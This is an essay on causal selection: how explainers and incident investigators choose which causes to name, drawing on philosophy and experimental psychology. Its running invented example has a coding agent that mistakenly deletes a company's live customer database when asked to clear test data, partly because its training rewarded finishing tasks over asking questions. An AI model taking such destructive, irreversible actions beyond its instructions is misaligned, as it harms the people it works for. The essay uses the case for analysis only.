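# Which Causes to Name: Causal Selection in Explanations of AI Behaviour and in Incident Reports

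## Why an explanation must leave causes out

Causal selection is the practice of naming some of the factors behind an event as its causes and treating the rest as background. People who explain a house fire mention the dropped cigarette and not the oxygen in the room, though the fire needed both. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether any principle governs this choice, and psychologists have more recently measured how people make it. The choice matters for AI because developers, investigators and regulators have to explain what AI systems did, and they tend to fix the causes they name.

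### The deleted database

In an invented case, a small company keeps its customers' orders in a live database. It also has a test environment, a separate copy of the system filled with made-up orders, where programmers can break things without harm. An engineer tells a coding agent to clear the test data. An agent is a model with tools that let it run commands as well as produce text. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, not from rules that programmers wrote line by line. Before acting, the agent writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer or action. In it, the agent mistakenly concludes that the live database it has reached must be the test copy. It then empties the database.

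Four circumstances mattered. The instruction did not name the environment. The company had given the agent credentials (stored passwords and keys) that opened the live database. The command ran without a confirmation step. Finally, the developer had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a procedure scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This training gave high scores for finished tasks and no points for stopping to ask a question.

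Each of the four is a causal factor, meaning anything that made a difference to the outcome, whether or not it appears in an explanation. The usual test is counterfactual dependence, which holds if the outcome would not have happened without the factor.

| Causal factor | Suppose instead that | Then |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction did not name the environment | the engineer writes "in the test environment" | the agent looks for the test copy and clears that |
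| The credentials opened the live database | they open only the test copy | the command cannot reach the orders |
| There was no confirmation step | the engineer must approve deletions and sees the database's name | she refuses |
| Training rewarded finishing tasks | training also rewarded asking when an instruction is unclear | the agent asks which environment she means |

Someone who invents a case can decide what goes in the last column, but in a real incident every row is a claim that needs evidence. Some rows are much harder to check than others. An investigator could rerun the agent with a clearer instruction in an afternoon, but to check the last row they would have to retrain the model under a different scoring rule, or find an otherwise similar model that was trained under one.

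A structural model puts the same information into a form that one can calculate with. It consists of variables and of equations that state how some variables depend on others. Let I, C, N and T stand for the four factors in the order of the table, each with the value 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and let D be 1 if the agent deletes the live database. Then

D = I × C × N × T.

All four factors had the value 1, so D was 1. To test each factor, we set it to 0 by hand, leave the other three alone and recalculate D, which is 0 every time. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, the philosopher James Woodward calls the two-factor version a conjunctive structure, because the effect occurs only when both factors are present. The equation is also symmetrical, since swapping any two letters on the right leaves it unchanged. So if people name the credentials and not the instruction,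 their reason must come from outside the equation.

Dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, as the philosopher David Lewis argued in *Causation* (1973). Suppose that a faulty clean-up script was about to empty the same database, and that the agent cancelled the script by starting its task. If the agent had never started, the script would have destroyed the orders anyway, so their loss does not depend on the agent's start. The loss does depend on the agent's command, because by then the script was no longer going to run, and the command depended on the start. Lewis counts one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, describe a different test used with structural models. One holds the back-up cause fixed at "did not run", even though it would have run, and checks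 whether the outcome then depends on the factor in question. They add that this test needs a rule about which variables one may hold fixed. On either approach, the fact that an outcome would have happened anyway is not enough to rule out a factor as its cause.

The deletion also depended on far more than these four factors. Bebb and Beebee give the example of sending an email, which depends on its author clicking a button but also on the electricity supply, oxygen in the room, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion. The deletion depended on all of these too, or on very similar things. If absences count as causes, the list has no end. The missing confirmation step is an absence, but so is the fact that nobody happened to unplug the server at the right moment. Some philosophers would exclude every absence. John Stuart Mill, in *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System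 of Logic* (1843), considers an army that the enemy surprised because a sentinel had left his post. He holds that the sentinel's absence produced nothing, because it was only the lack of something that would have prevented the surprise. But an investigator who followed that rule strictly could not list the missing confirmation step as a cause, and it may be what the company most needs to hear about.

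So any finite explanation leaves out nearly all of the causal factors. Mill says this usually does no harm, because the audience supplies some conditions for itself and others do not matter for the purpose at hand. When a man slips on a ladder and dies, nobody needs to be told that he had weight. The electricity in the database case can be left out for the same reason. But leaving out the credentials would mislead, because a reader told only about the vague instruction could not guess that the agent had access to the live system.

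### Finding, choosing and blaming

Someone who explains the deletion may be doing any of three separate jobs. The first is to find the causal factors by checking what the outcome depended on. The second, called causal selection, is to choose which of those factors to name. The third is to judge blame, which requires facts that the equation does not contain. The engineer's instruction made a difference to the outcome whatever she knew, but whether she was at fault depends on things like whether anybody had told her that the agent could reach the live database.

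Courts have a reason to separate causation from culpability. Bebb and Beebee point out that a court may need to establish what harm a defendant's negligence caused before it asks whether the defendant is culpable, and the answer to the first question can't help with the second if it already contains a verdict. Ordinary speakers separate the two less carefully. In the psychological work that Bebb and Beebee survey, Alicke and colleagues argue that wanting to blame someone leads people to overestimate how far that person caused the outcome. Samland and Waldmann suspect that participants asked about causes think they are being asked about accountability. Sytsma and Livengood go further and hold that responsibility is part of what "cause" ordinarily means. If any of them is right, report writers have to make the separation themselves, and readers may well take "the instruction caused the deletion"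 as an accusation even when the writer meant none.

### Where the choice arises

The equation for D shows one kind of choice an explainer makes, which is the choice among factors that operated together. The explainer can name the instruction, the credentials, both, or all four factors.

Causes also extend back in time. Suppose the credentials opened the live database because an administrator had copied a settings file in the spring to save an hour's work, and she was short of time because a colleague had left. On Lewis's account causation is transitive, so a cause of a cause of the deletion is also a cause of the deletion, and so on back without limit. Investigators have to stop somewhere, and many call the point where they stop the "root cause".

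Not everyone accepts that if one event causes a second, and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) gives an example from Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because he ducked. It sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused him to survive. An investigator tracing a chain of causes backwards would therefore do well to check whether each link made a difference to the final outcome, not only to the next event.

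The writer of an explanation must also choose how much detail to give. They could truthfully write "The agent deleted the database", quote the exact command, or, in principle, list every number inside the model at the moment it produced that command. We can also add detail to the small structural model with a variable A, which is 1 if the agent sends the deletion command to the live database. Then A = I × C × T and D = A × N. Together these equations imply the old one, and they also show where the missing confirmation step took effect.

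In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, Franklin-Hall (2015) calls the choice of which joint factors to name horizontal and the choice of how much detail to give vertical. In her example of a vertical choice, an ecologist explains why a county has many foxes by citing a springtime boom in rabbits, without tracing what each rabbit did. She observes that philosophers usually assume there is a right level of detail, even when they disagree about what it is, but treat the choice among joint factors as a matter of conversational convenience. She thinks it is a mistake to separate the two choices, because whether a factor ends up in the background depends partly on how finely one describes it.

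### Whether the choice is arbitrary

The low opinion of horizontal selection goes back to Mill. He says that when a person eats a certain dish and dies, people call the meal the cause, but the meal kills only in combination with a particular bodily constitution, state of health and perhaps even state of the atmosphere. The real cause is the whole set of conditions, and philosophically nobody has a right to give the name to just one of them. In his second example, a stone sinks in water, and one can truthfully say that it sinks because of the earth, because it lies within the range of the earth's attraction, or because it is heavier than the water it displaces. Almost any condition can be called "the cause". Mill takes the "capricious manner" of the choice as the best proof that it has no scientific ground.

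Lewis, writing more than a century later and with a different theory of causation, makes similar remarks about selection. He says people single out the abnormal causes, those under human control, those they think good or bad, or simply those they want to talk about. He has "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination" and asks instead what it is to be one of the causes at all.

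Both passages rest on a view that Bebb and Beebee call egalitarianism, which holds that the ordinary concept of causation does not select among causes, so everything that meets the conditions for being a cause is equally a cause. They connect it with the claim that causation is a relation in the world that holds regardless of anyone's interests or inquiries. The database case shows why the view is attractive. If the company had a rule against vague instructions, people might be more willing to say that the instruction caused the deletion. But if everyone ignored the rule, it would not have changed what the agent did or what it could access.

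Egalitarianism does not entail that selection is arbitrary, though the two views often occur together. Woodward distinguishes two claims in Lewis. The first is that there is a non-selective notion of cause, and the second is that selection is too unsystematic, or too irrelevant to philosophy and science, to deserve a theory. Woodward thinks the first is half right. Some causal judgements do not select, but there are several kinds of them and no single underlying concept. A poison's power to kill, for instance, does not depend on how often people swallow it. He rejects the second claim as wrong or at least exaggerated, though it is not clear that Lewis held it in so strong a form. Lewis sets selection aside without arguing that it has no principles, and in a footnote he allows that Morton White's treatment of it, in a book on historical knowledge, would meet his needs.

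Mill's own examples also suggest that the choice of cause is less capricious than he admits. He notices that people tend to name the condition that arrived last, or whichever condition they are insisting on at the moment. These patterns show that the choice varies with the speaker's purpose, but a choice can vary in this way and still be predictable to anyone who knows the purpose. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, noted that lawyers, historians and ordinary people would nearly all refuse to call oxygen the cause of a fire and would name a short-circuit or a cigarette. They concluded that the choice responds to context but is "not arbitrary or haphazard".

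Woodward bases his case on experiments. When an outcome needed two factors, people regularly rate the less normal one higher as a cause, and when either factor would have been enough, they favour the more normal one. He thinks these patterns exist because they serve goals. People may be picking out the factor on which it would be best to intervene to produce or prevent the same outcome another time. Or they may be looking for a good combination of necessity (without this, no outcome) and sufficiency (with this, the outcome follows). This dependence on goals does not trouble him, because once somebody has specified the goal, whether an answer serves it can be a matter of fact.

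The evidence would support Mill if people who knew the same facts and shared a purpose still named different factors, with no pattern that anyone could state beforehand. Woodward needs choices that an outsider can predict in new cases and that, ideally, change when the goal changes. The evidence on prediction favours him, but most of the experiments use simple everyday situations with two factors, and he leaves science aside. Some predictions were also wrong. In one experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard, an outcome required two moving balls to get past barriers, and both failed. The theories that Woodward examines predicted, on their most natural reading, that participants would prefer to name the ball that usually failed, but participants split evenly. This seems to count against particular theories of selection much more than it supports the general disorder that Mill described.

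None of this refutes egalitarianism. Its defenders can accept all these patterns and say either that the psychological process behind them produces false judgements, or that people who disagree with "the oxygen caused the fire" mean only that it is an odd thing to say. Bebb and Beebee argue that the usual experiments cannot settle the matter. A low rating does not show whether the participant thought the sentence false or merely unhelpful, and calling the process defective because it selects among causes assumes that egalitarianism is true.

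A regular habit is not necessarily a good one. Woodward imagines a malnourished patient who dies of an infection that a healthy person would have survived. Many other infections could also have killed the patient. A coroner will very likely record the infection as the cause. Someone who wants to prevent such deaths should name the malnutrition, since strengthening the immune system is plausibly better than fending off every infection separately. Woodward knows of no experiments on what people choose in cases like this, but he thinks there are good reasons to name the malnutrition even if most people would not. The company with the deleted database would be choosing as the coroner did if it named the engineer's instruction. The instruction was a real cause, but if the credentials stayed as they were, the next vague instruction could do the same damage.

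## How the question asked picks out causes

The engineer's instruction is a poor cause for the company to name if it wants to prevent another loss, but it can be a good answer to a narrower question. Suppose the same agent did the same job yesterday without touching the orders. Someone who asks why they vanished today wants to know what was different about today. The agent's broad credentials don't answer that, because they were just as broad yesterday. Many philosophers think that people who ask why-questions usually mean "why this rather than that?", often without stating the second half, and that the right answer depends on what "that" is. This alternative is called the contrast, or by some authors the foil, and an answer that takes account of it is a contrastive explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on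 explanation. He listed the contrastive character of explanations first among four findings that he believed most AI researchers did not know about.

### Why this rather than that

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel tells a story in which a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than other places. The story is apocryphal, according to the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, but it shows how a true answer can fail because it answers a different question.

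In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) builds a formal account on the same idea. He defines a why-question as a triple, Q = (P, X, R). P is the topic, the fact to be explained. X is the contrast-class, a set of propositions containing the topic and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which fixes what kind of reason the asker wants. If someone at a power station asks why a conductor is warped, she may mean this conductor rather than that one, or warped rather than straight. Either way, she may want the events that led up to the warping, or she may already know those and want the standing conditions that let them have this effect, such as a magnetic field. In every version she presupposes that the topic is true and the alternatives are false.

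Germund Hesslow applied the idea to causal selection. He calls what an event is compared with the "object of comparison". Cheng and Novick (1991) place him among the theorists who look for a difference between the event and a contrasting background. On this view, people explaining a house fire leave out oxygen because they are comparing the house with itself on days when it did not burn, when oxygen was also present. Hilton (1991), who credits Hesslow, shows how an unusual contrast brings out an unusual cause. If someone asks why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951, one can reply that in 1945 it did not fear nuclear retaliation from its enemy's allies.

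Peter Lipton stated the idea most exactly in his difference condition, which requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Q did not happen, so the comparison has to be with the history of what happened instead. Lipton's example in *Making a Difference* is a famine in India. A drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, when there was no drought. It does not explain why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought. The Indian government's failure to store food might explain that, provided that the other governments did store it.

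Lewis's competing proposal is to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford, and his explanation is that Monash invited him. His wish to see friends does not explain it, because he had friends in both places. But if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice. It would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. It would fail Lipton's condition, because Oxford's invitation would be the corresponding event. Lipton admits, however, that he has no general definition of "corresponding". Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, and that absence is clearly the wrong one to cite, but the condition does not explain why.

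### Three contrasts for one deletion

The loss of the orders required a vague instruction (I), credentials that gave access to the live database (C), a missing confirmation step (N) and training that rewarded finishing tasks (T). Somebody might compare it with any of the three cases below, each of which differs from it in one respect.

| Case | I | C | N | T | Orders lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
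| The deletion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Yesterday's run | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Another agent, given the same task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Another company | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

The engineer asks why today's run, rather than yesterday's, destroyed the orders. P is today's deletion, Q is a deletion yesterday, and the history of not-Q is the history of yesterday's harmless run. Yesterday she wrote "in the test environment", but the credentials, the missing step and the training were the same as today. So only the vague instruction meets the difference condition.

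Someone choosing between products asks why this agent destroyed the orders when another agent, given the same task on the same system, did not. The answer is the training, because the other agent's developer had rewarded it for asking when an instruction was unclear, and it asked which environment the engineer meant. The company's owner asks why she lost her orders when another company lost nothing. The answer for her is the credentials, because the other company uses the same agent, writes equally vague instructions and has no confirmation step, but its credentials open only the test copy.

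The causes of the deletion and the equation for D are the same whichever question is asked. The lack of a confirmation step mattered as much as the other causes. It is not mentioned in any of the three answers only because the three comparison cases also lack that step.

### When the contrast leaves a choice

Lipton modelled his condition on Mill's method of difference, which finds a cause by comparing two cases that share every possible cause except one. Real cases seldom match that closely. Suppose the other company has both narrow credentials and a confirmation step, so its row is 1, 0, 0, 1. Both factors then meet the difference condition, and the contrast gives no reason to prefer either. The two companies are also less alike than the question suggests. The company that lost its orders could have saved them by changing either factor, but the other would have to lose both protections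 before the same instruction did any harm.

One problem Lipton says his account leaves open is how to choose a cause when the cases differ in more than one way. One reply is that the explainer should name both factors, or look for a company that differs in only one. Some apparent differences also turn out to be irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university where each department admitted women and men at about the same rate, but a smaller share of women got in overall because they tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. If Janet applied to history and was rejected, her choice of department "screens off" her sex, which means that once we know the department, knowing her sex does not change the probability that she was rejected. Similarly, if two agents come from different developers and had different training, the developer's name may tell us nothing further once we know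 about the training. But this doesn't help us choose between the credentials and the confirmation step, since each made a separate difference.

A question may also have no clear contrast. "Why did the agent delete the orders rather than not delete them?" rules out none of the four factors, despite its contrastive form. Lipton's diagnosis is that the question depends on how the past would have differed if the deletion had not happened, and there are too many ways for an event not to happen. A specific contrast picks out one of those ways, and so supplies what Garfinkel called a "limited negation". The training explains why the agent deleted the orders rather than asking which environment the engineer meant, while the missing confirmation step explains why it deleted them rather than waiting for her approval.

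These contrasts are possible events that did not happen, so they have no history of their own, and Lipton concedes that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. For the deletion, we can use the structural model to work out which change would have led to the alternative. In a real incident, somebody would have to test or argue for the claim that a given change would have done so.

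Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones and holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Some investigators ask the plain question because they want a full list of causal factors, and their question is complete without a contrast. If they then have to shorten the list, they will need some other principle for choosing which causes to keep.

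The asker may also have chosen the wrong contrast. Sometimes the contrast rests on a false belief, as when a customer asks why this agent rather than its competitor deletes live databases, although the competitor has deleted several. Van Fraassen's account handles this well, because it treats the question as presupposing that the competitor does not delete live databases, so the proper response is to correct the customer.

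The mistake is harder to notice when everything the asker believes is true. Whatever today's run shares with yesterday's cannot explain the difference between them, even if the engineer does not know they share it. Lipton regards this as one of the neat features of contrastive questions, since it lets people hold more of the past fixed than they could list. But it also means that no correct answer to the engineer's question will mention the credentials, which were a danger on both days. A company that always compares a bad day with the day before will never find its long-standing problems this way.

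A defender of contrastive explanation can say that the theory was meant only to cover what counts as an answer to a question, and that choosing the question is a separate task. Lipton's own example of a car belching black smoke suggests how to choose one. Many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's running at all, so an owner who wants a repair should ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally. That seems right, but it moves part of Mill's problem to the choice of contrast, which people can make as capriciously as the choice of cause. The choice is now explicit, though, so people can argue about whether it suits the purpose.

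### Dependence on the question and on the asker

The database example shows that the right answer depends on the question, but not that an answer's truth depends on who asks. To show the latter, we would need two people who ask about the same event with the same contrast and want the same kind of reason, but for whom different answers are true. The engineer and the owner got different answers because they asked different questions. If the engineer asked the owner's question, she would get the owner's answer. "Because the instruction was vague" and "because the credentials were too broad" seem to conflict, but once each speaker fills in the contrast, both are true for everybody.

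In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, an earlier chapter of the same book, van Fraassen holds that the term "explains" is "radically context-dependent". He introduces context-dependence with the sentence "I am happy", whose truth depends on who says it. The example helps to show that little follows from context-dependence. If Anna says the sentence, it is about Anna, and whether she is happy does not depend on who wants to know.

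His own theory does come closer to the second claim, though for a different reason. On his definition, "P because A" is true if P and A are true, the alternatives to P are false, and A is the kind of reason the asker wanted. P need not have depended on A. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that unless van Fraassen restricts the relevance relation, anything goes. If someone wanted an astrological reason for the deletion, the position of Mars that afternoon would count as a true answer. Van Fraassen allows that even witches' spells may be relevant to the warped conductor, and he relies on a later stage, the evaluation of answers, to reject them. But people evaluate answers by the theories they already accept, so an audience that believed in witchcraft might keep the spells. Kitcher and Salmon argue that he can add the missing restriction only by admitting that theories have an objective virtue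 beyond fitting the observable facts, which he would not want to do.

An incident investigator has no such commitment and can require that the outcome depended on the factor named, as Lipton does when he asks for a cause of P. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) similarly assumes only that "why" and "because" convey dependence, usually causal, and derives several familiar features of explanation from how conversation works. On this account, the asker decides which comparison matters, but not what depended on what. Woodward likewise argues that the influence of social norms on causal selection does not threaten the objectivity of causal claims in general.

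### Stating the contrast for several readers

In conversation, people often guess the contrast well enough. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, gave 200 participants fifteen short scenes. One group read a question about each scene, such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and chose which of three contrasts the asker had in mind. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead predicted the choice of contrast best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. So people seem to work out the contrast by considering, once they know the outcome, what else could have happened.

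Four language models did the same task. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched the human participants' in 12 of the 15 scenes, and GPT-5.2's did in 10. Two much smaller models matched in 6 and 5. A person who asks a chatbot why an agent did something may therefore get a sound answer to a different question from the one they meant.

The writer of an incident report has a harder job than the participants, who had only three options and were told to assume that the asker knew what they knew. The report's readers know different things and expected different outcomes, so they can interpret even a short sentence differently. The philosopher Khalifa points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry calls for a very different answer from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than biology.

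Writing the contrast into the sentence is safer. If a report says "The agent deleted the orders because the instruction was vague", each reader has to supply a comparison, and the owner may well conclude that vague instructions are why she did worse than the other company. "The agent deleted the orders today and not yesterday because today's instruction did not name the environment" answers the engineer's question and shows the owner that hers is still open. The owner needs a second sentence that compares her company with the other one, and the person choosing between agents needs a third.

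The writer should also say how they know about the comparison case, since a log of yesterday's run is much better evidence than a guess about what another agent would have done. A contrast leaves out whatever the two cases have in common, so the writer should state any shared fault separately, as in "The credentials opened the live database on both days."

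## Why unusual causes get named

A contrast can leave more than one cause to name. Suppose a professor and an administrative assistant both take pens from a receptionist's desk, and later she has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Bebb and Beebee point out that contrasts cannot distinguish between the two people, because in each case the only plausible alternative is that the person did not take a pen. But if the department lets assistants take pens and expects professors to buy their own, people tend to name the professor as the cause. One common explanation is that people favour abnormal causes.

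A cause can be unusual because it is rare, like a sunny winter in Oregon, or because it breaks a norm about how people ought to behave, like a police officer denying a defendant his rights. The officer's act would break that norm even if police did it every day. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes rare events as violating statistical norms and acts like the officer's as violating prescriptive norms. It counts an event as abnormal to the extent that it violates either kind of norm, and leaves open how people combine the two.

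### Abnormal conditions and voluntary acts

Hart and Honoré had already worked out a version of this idea for lawyers in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They thought ordinary people and courts pick out causes using two distinctions, one of which is between abnormal and normal conditions. Oxygen is normal in a house, so it isn't called the cause of a fire there. But if a factory has to keep oxygen out of a manufacturing process and some leaks in, the leak could well be the cause of a fire.

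Their other distinction is between voluntary human acts and everything else. If a smoker carelessly drops a cigarette in some bracken, and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, the stranger caused the fire. People who trace the fire back to the stranger's act usually see no reason to go further. An act counts as voluntary in this sense only if the person does it freely, knows the relevant facts and intends the harm.

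In the database case, the deletion was a mistake, so nobody acted voluntarily in this sense. The choice among the causes therefore depends on abnormality, whether or not an AI system can act voluntarily at all. The factory example doesn't show which kind of abnormality matters, because oxygen is both rare in that process and against the rules.

### Pens, dice and motion detectors

Knobe and Fraser separated rule-breaking from rarity in 2008 with the story of the pens. In their version, assistants and professors both usually take pens, although the receptionist has repeatedly emailed everyone to say that only assistants may. The 18 undergraduates who read it tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did. Rarity cannot explain this difference, because both groups usually took pens. The sample was very small, but Bebb and Beebee list more than a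 dozen later studies that confirm the effect, which they call one of the most robust findings in experimental philosophy.

Icard and colleagues describe several of the follow-ups. When Phillips and colleagues changed the rule so that professors could take pens too, participants were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. Roxborough and Cumby tested a case where the usual behaviour conflicted with the rule. Assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors always took them despite the rule. People still tended to name the professor as the cause. Cushman and colleagues found that people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia also made opposing causal judgements about those who performed them. Readers of an incident report might therefore agree about what happened but disagree about the cause because their moral views differ.

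Rarity alone can affect people's causal judgments. Kominsky and colleagues told participants about Alex, who wins a game if a coin lands heads and his two dice total more than 2. In another version, the dice must total more than 11. In both versions, he gets heads and rolls a 12. Participants were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin in the second version, although the chance of heads was the same and only the dice roll had become less likely to succeed. Icard and colleagues use the term "supersession" for this tendency to give one cause less weight when the other is abnormal.

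Broken rules have the same effect. In another story, a motion detector goes off if two people are in a room, and Suzy and Billy both walk in. Participants rated Suzy as less of a cause when Billy was not supposed to be there. When one person was enough to set off the detector, Billy's rule-breaking did not affect her rating.

### When both causes were necessary, and when either was enough

Icard and colleagues explain these patterns with a measure of causal strength that combines necessity and sufficiency. A factor counts as sufficient to the extent that the outcome would still have followed if the background had been somewhat different. They suggest that people imagine alternative versions of an event, and that normal versions come to mind more often. When people imagine the factor C as absent, they test whether it was necessary. When they imagine it as present, they test whether it was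 sufficient. If P(C) is the probability of imagining C as present, then

strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

P(C) is higher the more normal C is. With purely statistical norms we can treat it as the frequency of C.

Suppose the outcome required both C and another cause, A, and both occurred. Without C it would not have happened, so the necessity of C is 1. C brings about the outcome only when A is present too, so its sufficiency is P(A). Substituting these values gives

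strength of C = 1 − P(C) + P(A)P(C).

This equals 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A)), so the strength falls as C becomes more common, unless A is certain. In the draft of his paper, Woodward says that the strength increases. This must be a slip, because he then concludes, correctly, that the formula favours the more abnormal cause.

In the database case, suppose that instructions are ambiguous in 10% of the agent's runs, that the credentials open the live database in 90%, and that the other two factors are always present. The instruction scores 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99 and the credentials score 1 − 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.19, although the deletion depended on both equally. The credentials score low mostly because ambiguous instructions are rare, which is another example of supersession. If instructions were ambiguous in 90% of runs, the credentials would score 0.91, with no change to the credentials themselves.

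The result is different if either cause was enough and both occurred. Suppose that the agent and a faulty script emptied the database at the same moment. Without the agent's command the orders would still have gone, so its necessity is 0. The command was enough whatever else happened, so its sufficiency is 1. The formula reduces to

strength of C = P(C),

and the more common cause gets the higher score. A has disappeared from the formula, which is why Billy's rule-breaking did not affect Suzy's rating when one person could set off the detector.

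Woodward reports a suggestion by the psychologist Patricia Cheng that people prefer the common cause here because they treat the question as a diagnosis. If either of two diseases could have produced a patient's symptoms, a doctor who doesn't know which one the patient has can reasonably blame the more common one. People in the experiments know that both causes were present, but they may reason as if they did not. The suggestion also covers a fire that needed both a match and dry leaves, if people ask instead what usually explains the absence of a fire. Matches are absent more often than dry leaves, so the answer is again the match.

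Earlier studies had not checked whether people prefer the normal cause when either cause alone is enough to produce the outcome, so checking this was a good test of the measure. Icard and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 480 online participants. Each participant read one version of one of four short stories and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a particular cause had produced the outcome. The first experiment varied whether someone broke a rule, and the second varied how likely the cause was. One story in the first experiment was about information disappearing from a computer network. Excluding people who had misunderstood the story left 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

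| Type of abnormality | What the outcome required | Mean rating, abnormal cause | Mean rating, normal cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule | both causes | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Breaking a rule | either cause | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Being unlikely | both causes | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Being unlikely | either cause | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The second row counts against the view that these judgements are only judgements of blame, because the person who broke the rule got the lower rating. Icard and colleagues accept that blame may play some part. When both causes were necessary, breaking a rule raised the rating less in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because participants did not want to give a wrongdoer credit for it. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, add that researchers often neglect what the people in such stories know. The experiments show only that the ratings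 move in the direction the formula predicts, and did not test whether people sample imagined alternatives.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2015) reach the same verdict on the pens without using probabilities. Their account, as Bebb and Beebee explain it, ranks possible situations by how normal they are, then finds the most normal situation that shows each factor making a difference. For the professor, he takes no pen, the assistant takes one and the message gets written, so nobody breaks a rule. For the assistant, she takes no pen but the professor still breaks the rule. The first situation is more normal, so the professor is more of a cause. Such a ranking is useful when nobody knows the frequencies. But Livengood, Sytsma and Rose (2017), in *Following the FAD*, found that the theory did not match people's judgements in several variations on a simple scenario, and they proposed a repair based on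 the idea that people are attributing responsibility.

### Correlation across imagined alternatives

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, agree that people imagine alternatives, but propose that people think C caused E to the extent that the two are correlated across those alternatives, at least in simple cases where nothing influences both. A high correlation means that E mostly happens in the alternatives where C does and mostly doesn't happen in the others.

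Their running example is a game with two boxes. The first contains one green ball and nine black ones, and the second contains four blue balls and six black ones. A player draws one ball from each box and wins only if both are coloured. Alice draws the green ball and a blue one, and wins. When an outcome requires two independent causes, C and A, the correlation between C and the outcome is

√[ P(A)(1 − P(C)) / (1 − P(A)P(C)) ].

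If people imagined rounds of the game purely according to the chances of drawing each ball, 0.1 for green and 0.4 for blue, the correlation with winning would be about 0.61 for the green ball and 0.25 for the blue one. The Icard measure also gives the green ball a higher score, 0.94 against 0.64, so we cannot use this game to tell which model is better.

Quillien and Lucas propose that, for each draw, people copy the actual result with probability s and otherwise imagine a fresh draw from the box. The value of s that best fitted their experiments was 0.73. With that value, people would imagine the green ball in about 76% of rounds and a blue one in about 84%. The correlations become 0.75 for green and 0.58 for blue, so the green ball still comes first, but by a smaller margin.

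Their first experiment used a game for which the two models make different predictions. A player drew one ball from each of four urns and needed at least three coloured balls to win. Each urn held ten balls, of which one was coloured in two of the urns and nine were coloured in the other two. Participants saw somebody draw four coloured balls. No single draw was necessary for this win, so the Icard measure gives higher scores to the likely draws. The correlation model gives higher scores to the unlikely ones, because in most imagined rounds the two fuller urns supply two coloured balls and the player wins only by getting a third from one of the other urns. The 37 participants gave the unlikely draws a mean rating of 6.45 out of 9, against 5.35 for the likely ones.

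In the second experiment, a player drew one ball from each of three urns and needed two coloured balls to win. Each urn held 20 balls, of which 1, 10 and 19 were coloured. In one version, the player drew a coloured ball from every urn. Participants gave the 10-ball draw the highest rating, 6.52, against 5.52 for the 1-ball draw and 5.12 for the 19-ball draw, so people do not always prefer the rarest cause. In the other version, the player drew a black ball from the urn with 19 coloured balls and still won. Participants then rated the draw from the urn with 1 coloured ball above the draw from the urn with 10, by 7.65 to 6.36. The chances were the same in both versions, but people who imagine alternatives close to what happened will often imagine the black ball again, and then the player needs coloured balls from both other urns. The third and fourth experiments further tested the assumption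 that people imagine such close alternatives, the fourth with video clips. Quillien and Lucas conclude that their model fits the judgements better than competing models do.

Woodward thinks the second experiment has a simpler explanation. People could pick the most likely combination of draws that was enough to win, then name the less likely draw in it. When all three balls are coloured, the most likely combination is the draws from the middle urn and the nearly full urn, so people name the draw from the middle urn. When the ball from the nearly full urn is black, only one winning combination remains, and its less likely draw is the one from the nearly empty urn. The same two steps give the right answer in the first experiment, which Woodward does not discuss. However, they only pick out one draw, whereas the correlation model gives every draw a score that researchers can compare with the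 ratings.

Researchers have not yet settled which model best explains how people select causes. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested several models on a more realistic situation, with uncertain causal relations and both near and distant causes, and found that a new sampling model did as well as the leading ones. For a simple event that required two causes, the models of Icard and colleagues and of Quillien and Lucas both predict that people will name the less normal one.

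### Whether norms make causation subjective

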